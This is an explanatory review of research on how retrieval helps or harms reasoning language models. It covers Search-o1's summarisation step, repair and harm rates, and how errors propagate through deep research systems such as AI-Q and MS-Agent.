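# Does retrieval reduce or introduce hallucination in reasoning language models, and when does retrieved text mislead?

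## How retrieved text reaches a reasoning model, and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. Its output can be fluent but wrong, and a confident statement that is false or unsupported by the model's sources is commonly called a hallucination. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by their remedy, into those that come from missing knowledge and those that come from bad inference. The usual remedy for missing knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches text from the web or a document store and gives it to the model along with the question. The model can then take the answer from this text instead of relying on what it learned in training. But retrieved text may be outdated, irrelevant or false, and a model that would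 have answered correctly without it may repeat its mistakes.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition that includes any system that spends multi-step computation beyond direct generation, including systems that call tools along the way. Because the model reasons in steps, the system can retrieve text at more than one point. In standard RAG, the system retrieves once, before the reasoning starts, using the original question as the query. In agentic search, the model decides during its reasoning when to search and for what. In *SoK*, a review of agentic retrieval, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain the move from standard RAG to agentic search by noting that a system that retrieves only once cannot search again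 when the first results are poor.

### One question from query to answer

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) told a deployed model with web search that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. The model searched once, got 18 results, opened none of them, and replied that the statement was accurate, citing paypal.com. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March.

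The error may have started with the query. It covered only PayPal's own site and paired Chriss's name with the job title, without a date, so it was likely to find pages from his time in the post. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls an error at this stage a pre-retrieval failure. The search engine then ranks the pages it finds. The page with the answer may be missing or ranked below older pages that match the query's words better.

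Usually only part of a page reaches the model. A web search returns a few words from each result, and the model has to open the page to see more. Document stores hold files cut into chunks, and a badly placed cut can remove the answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, for which they built a pipeline of the kind companies use. They asked which platform a company called Sunrise Holidays introduced in April 2019. The system found the right document, but the chunk began one sentence too late, after the words "online booking platform", so the system replied that the source did not specify the platform.

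Walters and colleagues ran seven model configurations on the same stored search results. Answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, against 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. These figures pool all the models, so they may overstate the benefit of opening pages, because the least accurate model, Qwen3-8B, also opened them least often. A cleaner comparison used 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma-4-31B endorsed 14 of them when it had to find the right page itself and none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. Qwen3-8B endorsed 16 of 49 when it had to find the page and 8 of 49 when it was given the page.

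Some systems, such as Search-o1, have a model summarise the retrieved web pages and pass only the summary into the chain of reasoning. The summary can omit the date that would show a page to be old, or add a statement that no page contains. The model cannot check the summary against the pages in later reasoning steps, because it no longer has access to them.

A model can also reason wrongly from good text. Hu and colleagues distinguish interpretation failures, where the model gets the answer wrong even when given only the right documents, from distraction failures, where it succeeds with those documents alone but fails when distractors are added. A distractor is a retrieved document on the right subject that does not help answer the question. An example from Leung and colleagues shows a simple interpretation failure. A company had cut its liabilities by $30 million, but the model added two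 figures from the text and reported $50 million. Mishra and colleagues describe agentic search as a loop in which the model adds each retrieved passage and intermediate conclusion to a working memory, then uses that memory to write the next query. A wrong conclusion at one step can therefore determine what the system searches for next.

In the last step, the model writes the answer with its citations. It may cite a page that does not support the sentence, or it may answer when the evidence is inconclusive and it should have abstained (declined to answer). For example, Leung and colleagues' system found nothing about whether a company had raised money in December 2018, and replied that the company had raised none.

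To find out which stage fails most often, Hu and colleagues reran questions that models had answered wrongly. They checked whether the needed evidence was among the results, then gave the model the right documents alone, then the right documents with everything else it had retrieved. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best systems in their test, the main cause was distraction, meaning that the model answered wrongly even though the evidence had been retrieved. *IRB* (2026), which presents a method for generating factuality benchmarks automatically, instead attributes errors mainly to the retriever. The models it tested did well when all the right documents were among the top five results, and much worse otherwise. The disagreement probably comes from the questions. Hu and colleagues chose facts that change quickly, so old and new versions of the same fact are retrieved together, and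 the model must still tell them apart.

### False statements and unsupported ones

Checking whether an answer is true and checking whether its source supports it are separate tests, and an answer can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a town's website says its bridge opened in 1931, but it opened in 1913. A model that summarises the page and reports 1931 is faithful to its source but makes a factual error, which is a statement that is false about the world, whatever the sources say. Suppose another model answers 1913 but cites a biography of the engineer that never mentions the date. Its answer is true, but it is an unsupported claim, meaning one that the supplied or cited sources do not back. Summarising the website more carefully would not correct the first model's error, and a better-informed model could still cite a source that does not support its answer.

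Yu and colleagues make the same division, under the names factuality and source faithfulness. They caution that when the task is to answer from a supplied document, a claim with no supporting passage is unsupported, but when an open web search finds no source for a claim, whether the claim is true remains unknown.

In practice, the two errors tend to occur together. Walters and colleagues asked models open questions and requested a source. The cited page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers, but in only 6 of 694 for current ones. The exceptions were the six citations that contradicted a current answer and the six that did not contradict an outdated one. A good citation score is therefore decent evidence that an answer is true, but the answer still needs to be checked.

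### Counting repairs and harms

To tell whether retrieval helped on a question, one needs two answers from the same model: one given closed-book, meaning from what the model learned in training with no retrieved text, and one given with retrieval. The repair rate, r, is the share of questions answered wrongly closed-book that become right with retrieval. The harm rate, h, is the share of questions answered correctly closed-book that become wrong. If a is closed-book accuracy, retrieval repairs (1 − a)r of all the questions and harms ah of them, so accuracy changes by

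(1 − a)r − ah

Suppose retrieval repairs 30% of a model's wrong answers (r = 0.30) and spoils 5% of its right ones (h = 0.05). A model that answers 40% of questions correctly without retrieval gains 0.6 × 0.30 = 18 points and loses 0.4 × 0.05 = 2 points, for a net gain of 16. At the same rates, a model that starts at 90% gains 3 points and loses 4.5, for a net loss of 1.5. The break-even accuracy is a = r/(r + h), here 0.30/0.35 or about 0.86. Above that, retrieval lowers the score even though it is six times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

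A small preliminary experiment in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) fits this pattern. It measured the error of numerical estimates, though, so the formula does not directly apply. Web search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet by 140% and of Gemini Pro by 77%. Of the four models, only GPT-5.2, which was the weakest without search, improved, and not by a statistically significant amount.

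The formula only describes results, and both r and h depend on the question. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested three small models with web search on the rules for shipping dangerous goods. Scores rose by an average of 25.0 points on questions that asked for an entry in the official list, but fell by 0.3 points on multiple-choice questions. The effect also depends on difficulty. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) inserted retrieved material into a model's reasoning on mathematics problems and compared the results with the same model reasoning at length without it. At the most favourable reasoning budget, the net benefit was 27.6 points on the hardest problems and 18.2 points on the next-hardest level.

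Retrieval can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on the text retrieved. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same questions under four conditions. It scored 48.6% closed-book, 70.1% with its built-in search, and 41.0% and 36.1% with two other search tools. The percentages imply a set of 144 questions, so the model answered 70 correctly closed-book and 18 fewer with the worst tool.

Most papers publish only the net change, which isn't enough to calculate r and h. The −0.3-point change on the shipping questions could mean that search altered almost no answers, or that it repaired about as many as it spoiled. A net loss does give a minimum for the harm rate, because repairs can only have offset part of the damage. For GPT-5.4 with the worst tool, h must have been at least 18/70, or 26%. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gives a far higher minimum under artificial conditions: it let models search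 normally but removed every document that supported the right answer. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% closed-book to 8.0%, counting a question as right if any of four attempts succeeded, so h was at least 82%. Ordinary search results are rarely this misleading, but the result shows that knowing the right answer from memory gives a model little protection when all the retrieved text points elsewhere.

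*Return or Revise?* (2026) is one of the few papers to report both flows, though for a slightly different task, in which a system drafts an answer and then revises it using retrieved passages. With a standard retriever, revision repaired 9.32% of all drafts and corrupted 3.05%. Reordering the passages by relevance increased repairs but left corruption about the same, so better retrieval can raise r without much change in h.

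### Do reasoning models hallucinate more without retrieval?

The value of *a* depends on the model. Early reports in 2025 disagreed about whether training a model to reason raises or lowers it. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while OpenAI found more hallucination in o3 than in the earlier o1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, closed-book, on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set. The results differed by training method. The methods were supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of reasoning, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for right answers. The table gives one pair of models for each training recipe, with accuracy in per cent.

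| Training for reasoning | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | LLaMA-3.1-8B → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models trained with the full recipe improved on both test sets. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell for all three models trained with reinforcement learning alone, and average accuracy across the two sets fell for all five trained with fine-tuning alone. However, these comparisons are between whole training pipelines, which also differ in data, rewards and much else. Because the measure is accuracy, a model that declines to answer scores no better than one that invents an answer.

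Later work tested the effect of reasoning more directly by switching it on and off within one model. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B recall facts, even for simple questions with nothing to work out. Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 20.6% to 26.2% on a cleaned version of SimpleQA when the researchers replaced its reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated many times. The content of the reasoning also mattered. Reasoning chains ended in a right answer 41.4% of the time when every checkable fact in them was true, but only 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this gap probably arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared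 chains for the same question.

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tabulates how often thinking turns wrong answers right and right answers wrong. Such tables are scarce for retrieval. On TriviaQA, switching on thinking in Qwen3-8B turned 11.74% of all questions from wrong to right and 7.50% from right to wrong. It therefore repaired about 25% of the wrong answers and harmed about 14% of the right ones. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the harm rate works out at 22% and the repair rate at only 16%, yet thinking raised accuracy by 7 points because the model had so few right answers to lose.

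Yu and colleagues surveyed 312 papers and reports available by the end of August 2026. They examined 58 sources closely for a comparison in which one specified change, with everything else held fixed, improved a model's reasoning but made it less reliable on facts. They found none, and note that this leaves open whether the trade-off exists. In *IRB*, reasoning models with retrieval gave fewer wrong answers than non-reasoning models with retrieval, including when the retriever returned the wrong documents.

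## Search-o1: summarising web pages inside a chain of reasoning

*Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) described one of the first systems to let a reasoning model search the web partway through its reasoning and to condense the pages before they entered the chain. The system needs no extra training and consists of two written instructions and a program that connects an existing model to a search engine. The model was QwQ-32B-Preview, an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

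Li and colleagues got the idea for Search-o1 by counting hedging words. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the model wrote "perhaps" more than 30 times in an average answer. They took this as a sign that it lacked knowledge a search might supply. They then ran the same model closed-book, with standard RAG, with agentic search, and with agentic search plus a step that summarised the retrieved pages.

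### From web page to reasoning step

The algorithm works as follows.

1. The model receives the question and an instruction that it may search, up to a fixed number of times, by writing a query between two special markers. It begins to reason.
2. When the model writes the closing marker, the program pauses generation and sends the query to Bing, which returns ten results. A second service fetches the text of the pages.
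3. The program makes a separate call to the same model, which the paper names Reason-in-Documents. The input to this call is the query, the pages and all the reasoning so far.
4. In this call the model first analyses the pages at length, then writes a short passage of useful information. If it finds nothing useful, it writes a fixed sentence to that effect.
5. The program inserts only the short passage into the original chain, and the model resumes reasoning from there.

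The cycle repeats until the model answers or runs out of searches. In slightly simplified notation, let q be the question, R the reasoning chain, kᵢ the i-th search query, Dᵢ the pages it returns and sᵢ the summary. The model draws the summary from

P(sᵢ | R before search i, kᵢ, Dᵢ)

and each later step of the main chain from

P(Rₜ | R before step t, q, s₁, …, sᵢ)

The pages Dᵢ appear in the first expression but not in the second, so they can affect the answer only through the summary.

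Li and colleagues keep full web pages out of the chain of reasoning because the pages are long and mostly irrelevant to the current step, so inserting ten of them can disrupt the model's reasoning. They also suspect that heavy training on reasoning had weakened the model's ability to read long documents, though they did not test this. A short summary avoids both problems. The model is given its earlier reasoning when it writes the summary, so it can produce a passage that follows on from the last step.

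The model cannot check the summary in its main chain, because it has no command for opening a page. It can only search again, which produces another summary by the same process. The summarising prompt requires accurate and relevant information but does not require quotations, web addresses or dates, so the summary may not show which site a claim came from. The program also leaves the longer analysis from step 4 out of the main chain, although any doubts about the sources would probably appear there. In the plain agentic search condition, by contrast, the model sees ten titles, addresses and snippets and chooses which pages to open, and their full text stays in the chain for later steps.

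### Errors in the published examples

The summarising instruction tells the model to extract information from the pages and also to "continue reasoning for the original question". The output can therefore mix what the pages contain with what the model has inferred, and the format doesn't separate them. The summaries in all three worked examples in the paper's appendix include the model's own inferences.

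The first is a chemistry question from GPQA, in which a compound with nine carbon atoms goes through three reactions and the task is to count the carbon atoms in the final product. The model searched for what happens when a Grignard reagent (a standard tool for attaching carbon groups) reacts with an aldehyde. The summary correctly stated that this reaction adds one carbon, making ten. But it also covered the two remaining reactions, which were not part of the query, and concluded that "product 3 should have 10 carbon atoms" on the assumption that they added no carbon. Ten was one of the wrong options. The correct answer is 11 because the third reaction adds another carbon.

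The main chain recovered. It used the count of ten for the first product, worked through the other two reactions itself, and reached the answer 11. It could do this because the number of carbon atoms follows from chemistry the model had already learned. If a summary contained a wrong date or name, the model would have no similar way to derive the right one.

In the second example, a competition problem about the tangent of 2023x, the summary gave a correct formula but described it as particularly useful for large values like 2023. This was poor advice, because the model would have to apply the formula about two thousand times. The model identified this problem, worked out a few small cases instead, and found the pattern and the right answer.

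The third example shows most clearly the problem of the main chain not seeing the pages. The question was whether two bands, Goo Goo Dolls and Echosmith, formed in the same city. The first summary placed the founding of Echosmith in Chino, California. The model searched again to confirm this, and the second summary placed it in Toluca Lake, Los Angeles. The second summary also stated that initial confusion over whether the city was Chino or Buffalo, New York, had been resolved, though no earlier step had linked Echosmith to Buffalo. Buffalo was the home of Goo Goo Dolls, which the model had looked up earlier, so the summarising call had probably taken the name from the reasoning it was given and attached it to the wrong band. A third summary reconciled the two Californian places by calling Chino the hometown. The main chain could not check which account the pages supported, and it kept searching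 until it reached its limit. Its final answer, that the cities were different, was right, but it would have been right with either Californian city, so it is not evidence that the summaries were accurate.

Li and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate successes, so the examples don't show how often summaries go wrong. The audits in the next section measure that rate.

### Scores in the four conditions

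The tests were GPQA, three sets of mathematics problems (MATH500 and the AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 competitions) and LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. The table gives the percentage of right answers, with the implied number of right answers in brackets.

| Test and number of questions | Closed-book | Standard RAG | Agentic search | Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 198 | 58.1 (115) | 58.6 (116) | 61.6 (122) | 63.6 (126) |
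| MATH500, 500 | 83.2 (416) | 84.8 (424) | 85.0 (425) | 86.4 (432) |
| AMC 2023, 40 | 82.5 (33) | 82.5 (33) | 85.0 (34) | 85.0 (34) |
| AIME 2024, 30 | 53.3 (16) | 50.0 (15) | 56.7 (17) | 56.7 (17) |
| LiveCodeBench, 112 | 33.0 (37) | 24.1 (27) | 26.8 (30) | 33.0 (37) |

Some of these differences are tiny. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so the scores for all four conditions on that test are within two questions of each other, and the AMC results are even less informative. The model's output is also partly random, so rerunning the same condition would change some answers.

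The GPQA gain of 11 questions is more substantial, but still not conclusive. Seven of the 11 were in chemistry, two in physics and two in biology. The paper does not report how many answers changed in each direction, which is needed to tell whether the gain exceeds chance. By the usual test for paired answers, it would be statistically significant only if about 25 or fewer answers changed, for example 18 from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. A larger version of GPQA, with 546 questions, gives better evidence. The model scored 51.8% closed-book, 54.6% with standard RAG and 57.9% with Search-o1, which is a gain of 33 questions over closed-book. That gain would be significant unless about half of all the answers had changed. The benefit on science questions is therefore probably real, at about six percentage points.

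No form of retrieval helped with programming. Standard RAG lost 10 of the 37 problems the model had solved closed-book, so its harm rate was at least 27%. Nine of the 10 were of medium or hard difficulty. Agentic search lost eight problems at those levels and gained an easy one. Search-o1 matched the closed-book total, solving one fewer easy problem and one more of medium difficulty. The problems had appeared only between August and November 2024, so the web may have held few solutions, and searches probably returned mostly distractors.

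A comparison with Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without reasoning training, supports the idea that long pages disrupt reasoning. Standard RAG with ten documents raised Qwen2.5's programming score from 25 problems to 29 but cut the score of QwQ, the reasoning model, from 37 to 27, slightly below Qwen2.5's. QwQ's drop may be partly because it had more right answers to lose. When Qwen2.5 decided for itself when to search (agentic search), it did no better than with standard RAG on GPQA or MATH500. It scored 47.0% on GPQA, compared with 47.5% for standard RAG, and 7.8 points lower than standard RAG on MATH500.

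Search-o1 beat plain agentic search by four questions on GPQA and seven on LiveCodeBench, and tied with it on the two competitions, but the two methods differ in more than the summary step. Plain agentic search showed the model snippets and let it decide which pages to open, whereas Search-o1 fetched and read the pages every time. Walters and colleagues found that models that answer from snippets make more errors than models that open a page, so some of Search-o1's advantage may come from reading more rather than from the summaries. A cleaner experiment would put the same pages into the chain once in full and once in summary.

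### Questions that only need a fact

Li and colleagues also ran six sets of general-knowledge questions, scored by whether the answer exactly matched the expected wording. Every form of retrieval helped on all six. On the two single-fact sets, QwQ averaged 38.4% closed-book, 47.6% with standard RAG, 47.8% with agentic search and 48.7% with Search-o1. Nearly all the gain came from having the documents at all, and standard RAG scored highest on one of the two sets, TriviaQA.

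On the four sets whose questions chain several facts together, the average score was 26.8% without retrieval, 33.9% with standard RAG, 41.8% with agentic search and 44.0% with the summary step added. Letting the model search again added more than the first retrieval did. This makes sense, because a model asked for the birthplace of a film's director has to find out who the director is before it can look up the birthplace. On 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the four, standard RAG added about one point and agentic search added 24. The summary step added about two points on average across the four sets.

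The contrast with programming fits the formula in the previous section. Without retrieval, the model got few answers right on these sets, so retrieval could turn few right answers into wrong ones, and a search could usually find a page with the missing fact.

### Failures that the scores conceal

In all the retrieval conditions, when a run ended without an answer, Li and colleagues substituted the answer that the model had given closed-book. A run can end this way if the model reaches its limit of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), for instance because long documents led it to repeat itself. If the substituted answer was right, it counted as a success for retrieval.

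A real system could use the same fallback, though it would have to answer every such question twice. In an evaluation, however, the fallback biases the measured effect of retrieval on reasoning in retrieval's favour, and the paper does not report how often it was used. The 10 programming problems lost to standard RAG are those still lost after the fallback was available. Either it was not used on them or the second attempt also failed, so in most of these cases the model probably finished its reasoning and submitted a wrong program.

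### What changed after January 2025

In April 2025, much of the same group released a successor, *WebThinker* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025), and reran Search-o1 on the finished version of QwQ-32B. Without retrieval, the finished model scored 64.1% on GPQA, above the 63.6% that the preview had reached with Search-o1. Standard RAG raised the finished model's score to 64.6% and Search-o1 raised it to 67.2%, so the gain from Search-o1 had shrunk from 11 questions to six.

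Standard RAG still harmed the new model's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic fields. On 500 of its questions, the model scored 9.6% closed-book, 7.2% with standard RAG and 10.8% with Search-o1. The percentages for each field imply that standard RAG gained four questions in the humanities and lost 16 elsewhere, ten of them in mathematics. The model had 48 right answers closed-book, so the harm rate was at least a third. On WebWalkerQA, whose questions ask for details deep within particular websites, standard RAG instead provided most of the gain. The model scored 4.3% closed-book, 31.2% with standard RAG and 34.1% with Search-o1.

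WebThinker changed the summary step in two ways. The summarising call became a small search agent, which can issue further queries and follow links before it reports back. The agent also no longer receives the whole chain of reasoning; a helper model reads the chain and writes a short statement of what the search is for, and the agent works from that statement and the query. This should make mix-ups like the one over Buffalo less likely, although Li, Jin and colleagues did not test for them. Without further training, the new design scored 68.7% on GPQA and 13.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, modestly better than Search-o1 on both. When the agent follows a link, the helper model condenses the page and the agent then condenses the result, so a claim can pass through two summaries before the main chain uses it.

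### Who should write the summary

Search-o1 had the reasoning model write its own summaries. Many later systems used a separate model instead, which can be smaller and cheaper to run, or larger and able to summarise more carefully. *SimpleSearch-VL* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements for an agent with 8 billion parameters that answers questions about images by searching the web. The agent averaged 69.8% over four tests with its own summaries, 67.9% with summaries from a separate model of the same size, and 67.2% with summaries from a 30-billion-parameter model.

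These results are only weak evidence that an agent summarises pages for its own use better than another model would. Three of the four tests used samples of 100 questions, and most of the gap comes from two of them, where the agent's own summaries led to between three and six more right answers. More importantly, Dai and colleagues had trained the agent with its own summaries, while the outside summarisers had no such training. An outside model trained for the job might do as well or better. The larger outside model did no better than the smaller one, which suggests that size alone is not what matters. The practical case for self-written summaries is stronger, because the agent finished 28.5% faster on the same hardware without a second model to run.

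Work on a related task also suggests that training helps. Agents that search for a long time must condense their search history to fit within the amount of text they can hold, and *ReSum* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to do this. It consistently beat the same model without this training and performed comparably to much larger ones. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a far smaller summariser, with 2 billion parameters, and has another model judge its summaries on how much of the original content can be recovered from them and whether they contain fabrications. Both systems condense a search history, so their results may not carry over directly to summaries of single web pages. But *SUMONE* checks the summaries themselves for fabrication, whereas *SimpleSearch-VL* and *WebThinker* reward the agent mainly for a correct final answer, which it can reach even from a muddled summary, as the Echosmith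 example shows.

The wording of the instruction may matter as much as the choice of model. Dai and colleagues ask for a factual summary of at most five sentences, without asking for quotations, so their agent, like Search-o1's main chain, receives a summary that need not quote the page. In *Search More, Think Less* (2026), OPPO's AI Agent Team has a separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, read each page and record why the material is relevant, "verbatim excerpts or minimally edited passages" from the page, and a summary based on those excerpts. This format would have required a supporting passage for the carbon count in the chemistry example, and no page about Grignard reagents in general would have supplied one.

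An excerpt makes it possible to check a summary, but doesn't ensure that anyone does. Because the summariser may lightly edit the excerpt, a program can't verify it simply by searching the page for the exact words. Even a genuine quotation can mislead if the summariser leaves out the sentence that dates or qualifies it. The OPPO team's experiments varied the number of search results and steps, but not the summary format, so they do not show whether the evidence field reduces errors. When the agent's history reaches 128,000 tokens without a confirmed answer, the agent rewrites its plan and drops all earlier history, including the excerpts, leaving it with only its own account of what they contained.

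## Where summaries of web sources go wrong: research reports and Google's AI Overviews

A deep research system uses several model calls to search the web, summarise what it finds and write a long report with citations. A statement from a web page may be rewritten three or four times before it reaches the report. At most of these stages, as in Search-o1, the model receives only the previous stage's output.

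*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors in three such systems to the stage that introduced them. The systems were MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, which held the top three open-source places on a public leaderboard. AI-Q sends each query to Tavily, a commercial search service, which returns text copied from the top three results and one paragraph summarising all of them. A component called the researcher turns this material into notes with citations, and the orchestrator writes the report from the notes of several researchers. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit divide the work in much the same way but summarise each page separately.

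### Testing each component against its own input

Hirsch and colleagues compared sentences from each component's output with the text the component had received. They did not check whether that text was correct, so a component that faithfully repeats an earlier mistake passes. They discarded sentences that need no citation, such as transitions, and had a judge model, GPT-5 mini, take each remaining sentence through these steps.

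1. The judge copies out every passage in the input that supports the sentence, and a program confirms that the passages appear there word for word.
2. If the passages together do not fully support the sentence, the error is a *hallucination* and the test stops.
3. Otherwise, the judge sets aside any passages that carry no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*, meaning that the component used material with no stated source.
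4. The judge then looks at the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is *uncited output*. If it has some, but they don't cover the passages that the sentence depends on, the error is *insufficient citations*.

The citation faults do not necessarily make the facts wrong. In one report, AI-Q's orchestrator correctly repeated a remark from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but dropped the citation the researcher had attached. A hallucination in this sense is an unsupported claim, which may still be true. When the orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for food safety, it added points missing from its notes, but some of those points do appear on the page it cited.

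Some components copy passages instead of composing sentences. For these snippets, the judge checks only whether the full page supports the passage. A snippet fails if removing it from its context has made it misleading or impossible to interpret.

The test covered 20 research tasks, with up to ten sentences or snippets per component from each. The table gives the share of these with any mistake.

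| System | Output | Written by | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Snippets copied from one page | Tavily | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Summary of all results for a query | Tavily | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher's notes | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Final report | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Snippets copied from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
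| MS-Agent | Researcher's notes | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Draft report | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Final report | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher's notes | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Final report | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

These rates combine hallucinations with citation faults, and the proportions vary a lot. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes in the AI-Q researcher's notes but 31% of those in its final reports. So about 56% of the sentences in the notes contained something unsupported, compared with about 10% in the reports. All the mistakes in MS-Agent's final reports were citation faults. The test treats each sentence in Tavily's summaries as citing the sources of all the results, so citation faults should be rare. Nearly all of the 62.0% are therefore probably statements that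 the retrieved text did not support.

### Does merging pages cause the errors?

The gap between 3.8% and 62.0% is poor evidence that a model goes wrong when it merges several pages into one summary, because the two outputs differ in more than the number of pages. A snippet is copied, so it can't add an invented fact.

Summaries of a single page make a fairer comparison. MS-Agent's had one mistake in 110 sentences, although a small model wrote them, so composing a summary isn't enough to cause frequent errors. MS-Agent passes very short pages through unchanged, which may make this error rate look lower. TrajectoryKit's single-page summaries had mistakes in 14.9% of sentences. Hirsch and colleagues attribute this difference to the model. If changing the model can raise the rate from 0.9% to 14.9% on much the same task, it could also explain a good part of the rise to 62.0%. The paper does not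 identify the model that wrote Tavily's summaries.

The best evidence that merging sources matters comes from TrajectoryKit, which uses one model throughout. That model made mistakes in 14.9% of sentences when it summarised one page and in 50.0% when it wrote notes from several. Most of the mistakes at both stages were hallucinations. Merging may not explain the whole difference, because the researcher, which writes the notes, also has to plan searches and work through their results. A cleaner experiment would have one model summarise the same three pages separately and then together.

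The measurements are also fairly rough. Twenty tasks is a small sample, and errors tend to cluster within a task. The judge chose the same label as human annotators for 38 of 50 sentences (76%). The annotators' instructions describe only sentences from final reports, so apparently nobody checked the judge on search summaries. Random mistakes by the judge could not produce a gap as wide as the one in AI-Q, but a consistent bias could account for some of it, for example if the judge often missed support spread over several pages.

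On balance, merging probably does add errors, but the study doesn't show how many.

### Which errors reach the report

A mistake in a researcher's notes reaches the reader only if the orchestrator uses it, so Hirsch and colleagues started from the final report and worked backwards. Among sentences that needed a citation, they first measured the share whose citations supported them. This share, called citation recall, was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each sentence that failed, they ran the four-step test on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator had made no mistake, they tested the component that had supplied the supporting passage, and kept moving back until they found a fault or reached a web page.

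In AI-Q, 200 errors (84.7%) began at the orchestrator, 35 (14.8%) at the researcher and 1 (0.4%) in the search summaries. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation faults.

The search summaries contained many mistakes but accounted for only one error in the reports, presumably in part because the orchestrator uses only some of what it receives. The method also traces each error backward and stops at the first fault it finds. If a search summary invents a fact and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and never reaches the summary. The 84.7% figure therefore probably understates how many errors began earlier.

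In one published trace, Tavily's summary of pages about a new United States Space Force office added that the office would share its tracking data with NASA, allies and civilian users through joint databases. None of the retrieved pages contained this claim. The researcher repeated it and attached the addresses of real articles. The orchestrator then condensed it to "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA [space situational awareness] databases" and cited three real articles. By the test's standard, the researcher and the orchestrator had both done their jobs correctly.

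In another trace, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, including commands that do not appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague recommendation and kept the citation. This makes the invention harder to spot, because a reader who checks the cited page will find the general subject and may not notice that the procedure is missing.

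TrajectoryKit failed in a different way. Hallucinations accounted for 95% of the errors in its reports, and a typical one attributed a precise but invented statistic to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator is a much smaller model than those the other two systems use, which fits the view that weaker models invent more, but Hirsch and colleagues did not test this by changing the model while keeping the rest of the system fixed.

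They tested two repairs to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with snippets copied from the pages those notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information. Each raised citation recall by about five percentage points, from 64.5% to 69.7% with the first and 69.6% with the second, and neither changed the reports' quality score much. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains could be due to chance, although a task-by-task comparison might give stronger evidence that they are real.

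The added instruction seems to have changed the type of citation fault more than it reduced the total. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation faults of all types fell only from 70% to 60%. The model apparently added more citations when told to, but often the wrong ones.

### What a summary leaves out

A sentence-by-sentence test can detect what a summary adds but not what it omits. *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent whose only memory is a running summary, so omissions matter a great deal. A single 8-billion-parameter model alternates between two jobs. As planner, it sees the question and the summary and chooses the next search. As synthesiser, it reads the new results and rewrites the summary. The system then discards the results.

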